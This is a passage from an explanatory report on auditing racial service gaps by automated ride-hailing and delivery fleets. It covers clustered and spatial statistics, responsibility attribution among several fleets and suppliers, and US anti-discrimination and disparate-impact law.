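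That is still good evidence of a gap, probably between 4 and 14 points. A smaller gap might not be statistically significant after the correction. If fleets had served 87 percent of requests in the mostly Black districts, the gap would be 4 points, which is nine standard errors without the correction but only 1.8 with it.

Collecting more requests from the same tracts would add little information. The 10,000 requests in each group carry about as much information as 385 independent ones, and 100,000 requests from the same 20 tracts would be equivalent to fewer than 400. Doubling the number of tracts would double the information. An auditor should therefore usually add another part of the city rather than another month of data.

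Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the need to cluster standard errors depends on how researchers sampled the data or assigned the treatment. Here, "mostly Black" describes a whole tract, so every request in the tract gets the same label and standard errors should be clustered by tract. In the Boston field test described earlier, by contrast, researchers randomly assigned passenger names ride by ride.

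### What to hold constant

A gap that isn't due to chance may still have a cause other than discrimination. Auditors usually investigate this with a regression, which compares requests that are alike in other respects. The result depends on which characteristics the auditor controls for.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite mistakes. Leaving out a factor that legitimately affects decisions can make a fair company look discriminatory, while including a factor through which a company discriminates can hide the discrimination. The paper illustrates the second mistake with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with the work. A regression that compared only people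 with the same education would have hidden the effect of this rule. Likewise, a study of mortgage redlining that held the borrower's neighborhood constant would have found no discrimination, because lenders were discriminating by neighborhood.

Controlling for past demand can hide a service gap in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people want a ride in each of two districts, but poor service held last month's trips to 400 in the first, while the second had 800. If a company sends 20 cars to the first and 40 to the second, both get one car for every 20 past trips. An auditor who controls for past trips finds no gap, although the first district has half as many cars for the same number of people who want rides.

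Trip length is usually safer to hold constant, since a long trip takes up a car for longer wherever it starts. But if a fleet avoids short trips and residents of one district mostly take short trips, controlling for trip length would hide the policy's effect. Brown's reassuring result for Lyft in Los Angeles, reported in Transfers Magazine, is evidence only about otherwise similar neighborhoods, so Black and white residents could still get different service on average if they tend to live in different kinds of neighborhood.

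For each control, the auditor can ask whether the company's own policies could have changed it. Rainfall is a suitable control because the company can't change it, but past trips are unsuitable because the company's policies could have affected them. Where the answer is unclear, the auditor should show the coverage gap with and without the control.

Jung and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the analyst to accept or reject each variable separately. The analyst first uses all the available information to estimate whatever the decision-maker may legitimately care about, such as the risk that a borrower won't repay, and then compares decisions about people with the same estimated risk. Finally, the analyst calculates how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect the decisions to overturn the result.

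They applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. The gaps were substantially larger than in an ordinary regression that controlled for every available variable.

For a fleet, the first step would be to estimate the cost of serving each request. But the company partly determines this cost. A pickup in a neglected district is expensive because the company keeps its cars elsewhere, leaving the nearest one 19 minutes away. The estimate should therefore assume that the company has stationed a reasonable number of cars nearby.

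### Checking cost and safety claims

If a company blames costs for a coverage gap, those costs should affect service in every district, so an auditor can test the claim on districts outside the dispute. Suppose that in the mostly white districts, the share of requests served falls by 1 point for every extra minute's drive from the depot. If the mostly Black districts are 4 minutes farther away on average, the same rule predicts that fleets would serve 87 percent of requests there. They served 82 percent, so distance explains 4 points of the 9-point gap and leaves 5 unexplained. If the standard error stayed at 2.4 points, the remaining gap would be only about two standard errors. The cost defense would then partly succeed, although the company chose the depot's location.

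Safety claims often rest on very few incidents. In the earlier comparison, the first district had two attacks in 5,000 deliveries and the second had ten in 100,000, so the first district's rate was four times as high. But if the risk per delivery were the same in both, the first district would still have at least two of the 12 attacks about one time in nine. A company that withdrew from the first district on that record would be acting on weak evidence.

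Another approach is an outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed for lending. It compares the trips that the company accepted. If those from mostly Black districts are safer or more profitable than those from elsewhere, the company may have held them to a higher standard. The test can mislead, as Jung and colleagues show with an invented bank. The bank approves everyone who is at least 90 percent likely to repay. Its white applicants are either 95 or 50 percent likely to repay, and its Black applicants either 99 or 50 percent. Black borrowers then repay more often, so the bank appears to have held them to a higher standard even though it applied the same cutoff to everyone.

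### Boundaries, neighbors and individuals

Redrawing area boundaries can make a coverage gap appear or disappear. Suppose four neighborhoods in a row each make 1,000 requests, and fleets serve 95, 75, 75 and 95 percent of them. If the row is split in half, both areas have a rate of 85 percent. If the middle two neighborhoods are grouped together, their rate is 75 percent and the rate for the outer two is 95. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024) warn in *Spatial Fairness* that a system may look fair by census tract and unfair by zip code, and they recommend reporting results under several plausible maps. Using several maps also makes it harder for a company to choose boundaries that make its coverage look better.

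Correcting for similar outcomes within a tract doesn't account for similarities between neighboring tracts. *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) notes that adjoining tracts share a labor market, a local government and many unmeasured conditions. If these shared conditions are the only problem, an ordinary regression mainly makes its estimates look more certain than they are. The estimates are also biased if a tract's outcome depends directly on its neighbors' outcomes. Ride-hailing probably fits this second case, as the Chicago study of Uber wait times assumed.

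In the worked test, suppose the 20 tracts in each group form four clumps of five, and service rates within a clump have a correlation of 0.3. The standard error rises again, from 2.4 to about 3.6 points, so the gap is now only 2.5 standard errors.

*A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024) gives an example in which two mapped variables have a correlation of 0.493, and the standard test puts the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance at less than two in a million. That probability is far too low, because nearby values of each variable resemble each other. The paper instead generates many artificial maps with the same degree of resemblance between neighbors and counts how often they produce a correlation as strong. According to *Recent developments in spatial econometrics* (2026), researchers now usually correct the standard errors directly. *Detecting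 Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2021) adapts this kind of testing to fairness by testing whether a resource's location is associated with a sensitive trait after accounting for the dependence between places.

As with Chicago's fares, a gap between areas can differ from the gap between individuals. If Black riders make 80 percent of requests in the mostly Black districts and 20 percent in the others, and everyone within a district gets equal service, the 9-point gap between districts becomes about 5 points between Black and white riders. But district totals can't show whether service within a district is equal. Depending on who made the 2,700 unserved requests, Black riders' success rate could be anywhere from 27 points below white riders' to 27 points above. To narrow that range, the auditor would need data on individual riders or a field test.

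### Searching a whole city for a gap

An auditor who tries enough maps will eventually find a gap. With 20 unrelated tests and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, deal with this by adapting the scan statistic, a method for finding clusters of disease. For each possible region, it calculates

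$$\frac{\text{likelihood of the data if the region has its own rate}}{\text{likelihood if one rate applies everywhere}}$$

and picks the region with the highest value. A computer then keeps every case where it is, assigns the outcomes at random many times, and searches each artificial map in the same way. The real result counts as significant only if it beats nearly all of the best results from the artificial maps. This accounts for the number of regions searched.

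Sacharidis and colleagues tried the method on 206,418 mortgage applications to Bank of America in 2021, of which the bank approved 62 percent. They divided the country into a 100-by-50 grid and found 59 cells with significantly unusual approval rates. The strongest result was in northern California, where the bank approved 84 percent of almost 8,000 applications. An earlier method, which looks for extreme rates, highlighted a cell in Iowa with only five applications, all denied.

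The scan can show an auditor where to look, but a high approval rate in California may reflect applicants' finances. The artificial maps also treat every outcome as independent, the same mistake made in calculating the 0.48-point standard error. For ride requests, the auditor should generate maps that preserve the similarity between neighbors. Saxena and colleagues object that such tests consider only location, although decisions based on location alone aren't unlawful. A finding becomes relevant to discrimination law when it also involves a protected trait such as race.

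Later work addresses redlining more directly. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding pairs of areas that are alike in legitimate characteristics but differ in a protected one, and comparing their outcomes. For fleets, a pair might be two districts with the same density and distance from the depot but different racial makeups. The auditor still has to decide what counts as alike, and Lettich and colleagues warn that someone could hide a badly treated area by merging it with better-treated neighbors.

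One method groups people by the combination of places where they regularly spend time, not only by home address. This would suit ride-hailing, where someone who lives downtown may struggle to get home from a night shift in a poorly served district. In thousands of synthetic datasets with unfairness built in, the method was good at detecting it and identifying who was affected. How precisely it located the places involved depended on how finely the researchers divided the map. The method needs people's movement histories, which a city might reasonably refuse to collect.

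A simpler safeguard is to search one month's records for a suspicious district, then test only that district on records from another month. A persistent problem should show up again, and most chance findings won't.

### All fleets together and each one alone

Two fleets that each accept 80 percent of requests everywhere can still leave a 16-point joint gap, as in the earlier example where refusals coincide in one district but not downtown. Adding up the companies' totals doesn't reveal the gap, because the combined acceptance rate is also 80 percent in both places. The auditor has to match the companies' records and count the people who got no car from either. If people try the second app only after the first refuses them, some of the gap will show up in each company's completion rate, but measuring all of it still requires matching.

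Companies may refuse to share the records this requires. The auditor could instead send test riders who request a car from every app at once and note whether any arrives within, say, ten minutes. The measurements need to cover the same period. Jiang and colleagues, for example, compared 40 days of Uber and Lyft data from San Francisco with taxi records from the same dates.

Combined relative outflow is a rougher check. In the earlier example, the two fleets together brought in 2,000 trips and took out 1,570, a ratio of 0.79. If the second fleet had taken out 1,370 trips instead of 970, the combined ratio would be 0.99, which suggests that it was carrying the people the first fleet had left behind. But the combined ratio can't be compared with a rival fleet's, so the good train could again explain a low ratio. The auditor would have to compare the district with others that have similar transit.

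| Each fleet alone | All fleets combined | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in every fleet | Gap | The fleets have a common problem, such as low density or the same faulty map, or each has its own reason to stay away |
| Gap in one fleet | Gap | That fleet is large, or many residents can't use the others |
| Gap in one fleet | No gap | Other fleets are filling in, at least for now |
| No gap in any fleet | Gap | The fleets refuse the same people, or fewer residents can use more than one |
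| No gap in any fleet | No gap | There is no gap in this measure, though people who no longer request rides may be missing |

The third result could still matter to a resident who has only one app, and it would change if the fleet filling the gap left the city. The joint-gap formula describes the fourth result.

A small fleet may appear to have no gap because it has too few records. If it received only 100 requests from each group, five from each tract, with the same rates of 82 and 91 percent, the 9-point gap would have a standard error of about 5.2 points. The gap would be only 1.7 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. The auditor should therefore report the range of gaps consistent with each fleet's records. For this fleet, the range would run from about 1 point in the district's favor to about 19 points against it.

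## Tracing a gap to particular agents

If matched records show that residents of a district can't get a car from any fleet, the auditor knows that the market underserves the district, but not how much any one agent contributed. An agent's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Logs record only what happened, so the auditor has to reconstruct the alternative. The methods for doing this come from philosophy, game theory and computer science. Researchers have tried them on simulated patients, card games and small invented examples, but not on the service records of vehicle fleets.

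### The records an auditor needs

Trip logs record only what the cars did. To work out what they might have done instead, the auditor also needs to know what each program was built to maximize, what it predicted and who could have changed it.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Each program's objective, with its weights and penalties | Whether the program would have avoided the district even with a correct forecast |
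| The forecasts in force at the time, and the data behind them | Whether the program avoided the district because it predicted few requests |
| Dispatch and refusal logs, including the moves of idle cars | What each agent did, and in what order |
| Supplier contracts and version numbers for models, maps and data | Whether seemingly independent agents relied on the same source |
| Approvals of each objective, forecast and supplier | Who had the power to change it, and what they knew |

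A reconstruction has to use the original forecasts. If a company has overwritten last year's forecast with a corrected version, the reconstruction may show its program serving a district that it actually avoided.

For banks, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a registry that lists every agent's version, owner, purpose and underlying models, plus a graph showing which agents share models, data or tools. *AUDITA* (2026) adds records of who delegated authority to each agent and what duties came with it. One company could keep such records for its own agents, but with three competing fleets, no company can see the whole graph, so a regulator would have to assemble it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents in general.

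### One case, three answers

Three equal fleets all avoid a district. One fleet alone would have too few cars to keep waits tolerable, so the district counts as served only if at least two fleets send cars.

**The but-for test** asks whether the outcome would have happened without a particular action. If one fleet had sent cars and the other two had not, the district would still have gone unserved, so by this test none of the three fleets caused the gap. Chockler and Halpern describe the same difficulty in *Responsibility and Blame* with an election won 11–0, in which no single vote made a difference. The test is narrow but useful because it shows whether an agent could have prevented the outcome by changing only its own action.

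**The Shapley value**, a rule from game theory, divides the whole gap among the agents. Let $v(S)$ be the improvement if the fleets in a set $S$ send cars and the others don't. Here it is 0 for fewer than two fleets and 1 for two or more. With $n$ fleets, the share of fleet $i$ is

$$\sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where the sum covers every set $S$ that leaves out fleet $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of fleets in the set. In other words, the fleets send cars one after another in a random order, and the credit goes to whichever one tips the district into being served. That is always the second fleet to arrive. Each fleet is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one third.

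**Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility** measures how close an agent was to making the difference. It is

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this agent. If one other fleet had sent cars, any remaining fleet could have settled the matter, so $N$ is 1 and each fleet's degree is one half. The three degrees add up to 1.5, so a regulator can't use them directly to divide a fine. They do seem to match ordinary judgment. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which this measure predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple but-for measure did.

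The table adds two variations. In one, either a large fleet alone or two small fleets together could serve the district. In the other, three equal fleets follow a forecast from the same supplier. Correcting the forecast would bring all three into the district, but any fleet could also have overridden it.

| Case | But-for cause | Shapley share | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal fleets | None | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
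| One large fleet, two small | Large fleet | Large 2/3, small 1/6 each | Large 1, small 1/2 each |
| Three equal fleets, one forecast supplier | Supplier | Supplier 1/2, fleets 1/6 each | Supplier 1, fleets 1/2 each |

The supplier is the only party in the last row that could have closed the gap alone, even though it never refused anyone a ride and appears in no dispatch log. An auditor who considers only the fleets would divide responsibility for the whole gap among them.

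Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) simulated a similar case in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. Four agents moved through a graph, and the group earned a reward whenever at least $m$ of them chose a particular action, but none ever did. When $m$ was 2, testing the agents one at a time assigned no blame, while the Shapley value divided all of it among them. When $m$ was 1, any agent could have earned the reward for the group alone, so one-at-a-time testing assigned the full blame to each of the four.

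The same problem arises with programs inside one company. In the earlier example, three programs each cut a district's success rate to 90 percent of the downtown rate, together leaving it about 27 percentage points short. Fixing any one program alone would recover 8.1 points. Fixing all three would recover 27.1 points, more than the 24.3 obtained by adding the individual repairs, because each repair is worth more once the others are in place. The Shapley value assigns about 9 points to each program.

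### Before anyone uses the shares

Some of a gap may be unavoidable, and the auditor should subtract that part before dividing the rest among the agents. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars approaching an icy junction, where they crash if neither stops. When they brake, the first car fails to stop 20 percent of the time and the second 60 percent. Even if both brake, they crash with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If neither brakes, a crash is certain, so the decisions not to brake account for the remaining 0.88. The Shapley value assigns 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because the first was more likely to stop if it braked. By the same reasoning, a fleet with spare cars nearby would bear more responsibility for a gap than one whose cars were all busy.

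Fining companies in proportion to their Shapley shares could penalize a fleet for improving its service. Suppose fleet A concentrates its cars in the southern half of a district and serves 40 of every 100 requests, while fleet B stays away. If A spread its cars over the whole district, it would serve 50. If B covered the northern half, the two fleets would together serve 80 with A concentrated in the south, but 65 with A spread out. When A spreads out and B still stays away, A serves 10 more requests, yet its share of the shortfall rises from 5 points to 7.5. This happens because A's share depends partly on how well its plan would work if B covered the north. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this flaw while also dividing the entire shortfall, treating equivalent agents equally and assigning nothing to agents that made no difference.

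When records are incomplete, an auditor has to guess how each agent behaved. In the same simulations, Shapley shares computed from a best guess typically assigned too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. The auditor could instead report, for each fleet, the lowest share consistent with the evidence. That protects companies from unfair blame but leaves more of the gap unassigned. It would also benefit a company that kept poor logs, so a regulator using this method would have to make the logs mandatory.

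Degrees of responsibility also depend on how a cause is defined. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) discuss an assassin who poisons a victim's coffee only after seeing a bodyguard add the antidote. A standard definition makes the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, although the coffee would not have been poisoned without it. When the researchers corrected for such cases in a simulated card game, the largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility was 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method. In the fleet case, each degree of one half rests on the assumption that another fleet might have come. That assumption is doubtful if the other two programs could never have entered the district.

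A company might also lower its score by adding redundant rules. Suppose one of the three fleets has three separate rules, each enough to keep its cars out. Any one rule would matter only if the company dropped the other two and another fleet sent cars, so each rule's degree is one quarter. The methods that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose remove this advantage. An auditor using the simpler formula should treat the company's decision to stay away as a single action.

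### Replaying the month

For real fleets, the auditor has to estimate $v(S)$ by simulation. The auditor builds a model of the city, runs each fleet's program in it, and checks that the model reproduces the recorded month. They then change one decision and rerun the month. The number of possible combinations of staying away and sending cars grows from eight for three fleets to over a million for 20, so in larger cases the auditor has to sample combinations.

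The most important choice is whether to hold the other agents to their recorded actions or let them respond to a change in one agent's behavior. Correcting the supplier's forecast closes the gap if the fleets respond to it, but has no effect if they repeat their recorded actions.

Letting others respond can also turn a benefit into a harm. Suppose fleet B serves 30 of 100 requests in a district one evening, while fleet A has no cars there. The auditor adds four of A's cars, which can serve 25 requests, including five that B would have served. If B's cars stay, the district gets 50 rides, so A's absence seems to have deprived it of 20. But if all of B's drivers leave because of the extra idle time, the district gets only the 25 rides from A's cars, five fewer than it had without them.

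Holding the other agents fixed is reasonable for a single evening, when rivals have little time to react. For a decision that lasts for months, the auditor should let them respond, as they would have in reality. The auditor should report both results, since a large difference means that much of A's effect depends on how B responds.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) shows how to isolate the part of an action's effect that runs through another agent. In its hospital example, an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override it. A different recommendation might look better only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. To measure the effect through the clinician, the method keeps the AI's original recommendation but has the clinician act as if the AI had made the other one. In the fleet example, A stays away while B leaves as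 if A had come. The district then gets no rides, so the effect through B is a loss of 30.

That loss of 30 and the gain of 20 with B held fixed don't add up to the total effect of −5, because A's cars add 20 rides while B is there but 25 once B has left. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) proves that the correct sum uses the second figure, which gives −30 + 25 = −5. The paper applies its formula to a simulated patient with sepsis whose treatment fails. Overriding the AI at one step would have given an 82 percent chance of success. About 46 percent of that improvement would have come from how the clinician and the AI acted afterward, and the rest from the treatment's effect on the patient.

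A replay also relies on assumptions that data can't test. Suppose riders in a district get a car on 40 percent of attempts when a fleet stations no cars nearby and on 60 percent when it does. One evening, with no cars nearby, a resident fails to get a ride. If stationing a car nearby never makes matters worse for a rider, the probability that it would have helped this resident is one third. Without that assumption, the probability could be anywhere from one third to one. This uncertainty matters when an auditor investigates one person's complaint, but much less when the auditor measures a monthly coverage gap, for which the 20-point difference in averages is usually enough.

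If a company lets language-model agents decide where its cars go, the auditor can replay their decisions too. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step of an agent's run, samples many new continuations, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Repeated sampling is necessary because the same agent may choose differently the next time.

### When no agent could have prevented the gap

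Naumov and Tao (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that people use "responsibility gap" for two different problems. One is that a machine made the decision, and machines may not be able to bear responsibility. The other is that a group's way of deciding leaves no single member responsible, whether the members are machines or people. The three fleets have the second problem, so replacing every program with a human manager wouldn't solve it.

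In this literature, an agent is responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. None of the three fleets had such an action. Making them decide in a fixed order, with each seeing the earlier choices, identifies responsible fleets only in some cases. If the first fleet sends cars and the other two stay away, both of those are responsible, because either could have completed the service. But if the first two stay away, no fleet is responsible, because neither of them could count on the third, and the third could not provide the service alone.

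Naumov and Tao proved that, when everyone can see all earlier choices, a process has no responsibility gaps only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that, however events unfold, there is a point at which one agent can secure either outcome alone. Their example is a dean who can decide a question or hand it to a committee that votes by majority. The dean is always individually responsible, though no committee member ever is. A city agency with the power and money to supply the missing cars would be in the dean's position, responsible in the sense that it could have prevented the service gap even if the companies had behaved worse.

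Their result is more complicated when agents can't see everything, because an agent must also know which action would prevent the outcome. A company that can't tell whether a rival has sent cars doesn't know whether its own cars would be enough to complete the service. Publishing each fleet's coverage by district would remove that excuse.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study how hard it is to check a process for gaps in advance. In their model, agents each act once, in a fixed order, under rules written as a compact logical formula. The process is free of gaps if, *for every* combination of choices that ends badly, *there is* an agent with an alternative that would have prevented the bad outcome *for every* later choice by the others. This three-layered question is Π₃-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem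 in Π₃, a class on the third level of a hierarchy of increasingly hard problems.

This rules out a fast procedure that works for every such process, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But gaps can be avoided. Jiang and Naumov conclude that many processes have none, and a designer can deliberately build one without gaps. Small cases are also easy to check. Three fleets with two choices each have eight combinations, which an auditor can go through by hand, while 30 programs with two choices each have over a billion. The theorem also doesn't prevent an auditor from tracing a gap that has already happened, which is easier because the auditor knows which choices the agents made.

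De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to make a named person responsible for each control instead of trying to verify that no gaps exist. This is sensible for a bank with hundreds of interacting components. It would also be sensible for three fleets, but for a different reason, since three fleets are not hard to check.

### Many hands

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) defines a "many hands" problem as one in which so many people contributed to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible for it. The mathematics above can show who contributed to the outcome or who could have prevented it, but not who deserves blame, which philosophers disagree about.

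Some hold that **nobody is blameworthy**. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where machines learn to act in ways their makers can't predict. On this view, society must either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for what they do. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap can't be closed "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can cope "deflationists". *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the philosopher John Danaher's argument that some gaps are desirable because they spare people the burden of tragic choices.

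Unpredictability is a weak excuse for service redlining. A company may be unable to predict where a learning program will send a particular car, but it can see within weeks that waits in one district are four times as long as those downtown. A stronger excuse is that the fleet could not have changed anything alone, but this fails if the company knew that a rival was willing to serve the district too.

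Others hold that **designers and owners answer for what they could foresee**. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for artificial agents should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Chockler and Halpern account for foresight by defining blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given what it knew or ought to have known. A doctor whose drug kills a patient is fully responsible in the causal sense, but may not be to blame if the danger was unknown.

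Suppose one of the three fleets stays away, believing that each rival will independently send cars with probability $p$. Its degree of responsibility will be one half if neither rival comes and 1 if exactly one does. If both come, there is no gap. Its blame is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{2} + 2p(1-p)$$

If the fleet knows that neither rival will come, its blame is 0.50. If it has good reason to think each is 90 percent likely to come, its blame is about 0.19. At 50 percent, its blame is about 0.63, because there is then a good chance that its choice decides the outcome. Each company will say that it expected the others to serve the district, and the approval records can show whether anyone believed this at the time.

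The same standard applies to suppliers. A vendor that trained its forecast only on completed trips should have foreseen that the forecast would underestimate demand where service was poor. The vendor is more to blame if it knew that every fleet in the city bought the forecast, since no fleet would then correct another's mistake. The fleets still share the blame, because each could have compared the forecast with a survey or a trial week of extra cars. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the European Union's AI Act largely overlooks the outside developers of tools that AI agents use, so an inquiry that follows legal categories could miss the supplier.

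A third view is that **the group itself is responsible**. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) argues that a group of agents moving through shared space can be causally responsible for an effect even when no member is. Blaming everyone present would create the opposite problem, a "glut" of responsible agents, so the paper looks for the smallest groups that had the effect. In the fleet case, every pair of fleets is such a group, because the district goes unserved if any two stay away.

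Holding a group responsible makes most sense when the group can deliberate and change what it does. A company can do this even if no single employee caused the gap in service. Three competing companies can do it only if someone creates a body through which they can decide together. Until then, holding the industry responsible gives no particular company a reason to send a car to the underserved area.

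Inside a company, the chain of command normally determines who is accountable for a failure. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that systems of many AI agents lack such a chain, because the coordinating program has no access to the other agents' reasoning and those agents lack the wider context. People may then blame a nearby human who couldn't have prevented the failure, such as a dispatcher who was on duty but had no power to change the forecast. The auditor therefore needs to know who approved each program as well as who was operating it.

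## Who can be held legally responsible

A court or regulator can hold an agent liable for a gap in service only if the agent contributed to the gap and broke a law, permit or contract. No US court appears to have decided a case about service redlining by an automated fleet, so applying the law to such a fleet mostly means reasoning from cases about housing, jobs, taxis and deliveries.

| Route | Who can be held liable | What someone must prove | Does a gap caused by several firms fit? |
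|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination | The company or person that decided | Race was the reason | Only for firms that acted because of race |
| Disparate impact, where a law allows it | The company with the policy | The policy caused an unjustified disparity | Poorly |
| Consumer protection | The company that made the promise | It misled customers | Poorly |
| Antitrust | Companies that agreed with each other | An agreement | Only if they agreed |
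| Permit or common-carrier duty | The permit holder or carrier | It failed to provide the required service | Yes, if the duty covers the whole market |

### Which US civil-rights laws reach a ride or a delivery

Most federal civil-rights statutes cover particular activities, which largely exclude private rides and deliveries. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in public accommodations, but its list consists mainly of hotels, restaurants, gas stations and places of entertainment. The Fair Housing Act covers housing. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers private transportation companies, but it protects disabled riders, not districts where people of a particular race live.

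Section 1981 is the federal law that most clearly applies to a private fleet. It dates from 1866 and gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, which includes buying a ride. But a rider who sues must prove that the company intended to discriminate and, since a Supreme Court decision in 2020, that the rider would have been served if not for race. This is easier to prove against a driver who cancels after seeing a Black passenger's name than against a program that keeps cars near downtown. Someone who stopped opening the app years ago would also struggle to identify a contract that the company refused.

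In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a government discriminates intentionally only if it acts because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. Courts often apply this constitutional test to claims under statutes. A company that notices a gap and leaves it alone may therefore avoid liability for disparate treatment, although the figures its staff saw could help prove intent. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* describes disparate impact as an important source of evidence in intentional-discrimination cases.

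Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies to organizations that receive federal money. That usually includes transit agencies, but not a robotaxi company that relies on fares and investors. The two are starting to work together, and *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that Waymo has announced plans to operate a transit service for Chandler, Arizona. If federal money pays for such a service, Title VI could apply to it. But since 2001, private individuals have been able to sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination.

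### Disparate impact in three steps

Disparate-impact law doesn't require proof of intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Disparate Impact Claims Under the Fair Housing Act* describes a three-step test in which the burden of proof shifts between the two sides. New Jersey spells out a version for public accommodations in the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), in effect since December 15, 2025:

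1. The person complaining shows that a policy has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The company shows that the policy is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The person complaining shows that a less discriminatory policy would achieve the same interest.

The state's anti-discrimination statute counts public conveyances and stores as public accommodations, so these rules probably cover both rides and deliveries. Each side needs empirical evidence, such as census data or surveys. Residents' accounts of missed rides can support a claim but can't establish one on their own.

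Under the rules, a choice of location can also be discriminatory. In one example, a contractor refuses bids from people who live in an area where most residents are people of color, which resembles drawing a service boundary. Residents could challenge a boundary once the company had approved or announced it, even before launch, but not while staff were still debating it.

The earlier simulation of same-day delivery by Chen and colleagues shows how the third step might decide a case. Restoring service to the sparse region in that simulation cut total deliveries by 6.2 percent. If a real company had nearly stopped serving such a region and most of the region's residents were Black, the disparity would be obvious. The company could plausibly call efficient dispatch a core interest. The parties would then dispute whether a dispatcher that makes 6.2 percent fewer deliveries still achieves that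 interest.

New Jersey leaves this question to the facts of each case. The US Justice Department took a stricter view in a June 2026 opinion on employment law. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*, the department would require an equally effective alternative. An alternative with a 6.2 percent loss would probably fail that test. But by the end of the year-long version of the simulation, the fairer dispatcher was completing more deliveries, so the result could depend on whether the evidence covers a day or a year.

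Who must prove the third step depends on the type of case. In New Jersey housing cases, the housing provider must show that no less discriminatory alternative exists. In public accommodations cases, the person complaining must show that one does, and would first have to obtain the company's dispatch program or build a convincing copy.

### The policy and the cause

The leading case on causation is the US Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit argued that a state agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court accepted that the Fair Housing Act allows claims without proof of intent, but it required more than a statistical disparity. *Robust Causality Requirement* (2018), from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a US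 civil-rights group, explains that a plaintiff must identify the policy that caused the disparity, and that a one-time decision may not count as a policy. When the case returned to the trial court, the nonprofit lost because it had challenged the agency's use of discretion without identifying a specific policy.

The same nonprofit later sued the owners and the management company of several apartment complexes near Dallas that refused tenants with federal housing vouchers. According to Justia's *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the nonprofit hadn't alleged facts showing "robust causation". A company operating a fleet could similarly argue that older segregation determined who lives in the spread-out district, and that the company merely applied one cost rule everywhere.

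How well a claim survives these requirements depends on what produced the gap:

- **A zone boundary** is the easiest target. A company that keeps a district outside its service area month after month has a policy, even if a program drew the line.
- **Several programs inside one company** make it harder to name the policy. Federal employment law lets a plaintiff challenge a whole decision-making process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. A court could apply the same reasoning to the process that turns a request into a ride, but no federal statute requires this for rides.
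- **Drivers who choose where to work** let a company argue that it has no policy on the matter. But the company sets the pay formula, and decides whether drivers see a destination before accepting. Those are policies, and they influence where drivers go.

When several fleets avoid a district, plaintiffs can avoid some of the difficulty of proving causation by suing each company over its own failure to serve the district. If one fleet alone couldn't have made waits tolerable, its absence wasn't a but-for cause of the district's lack of service, but the company's policy still kept its own cars out. The company would reply that residents lost nothing they could have used, since waits would have been too long even with its cars.

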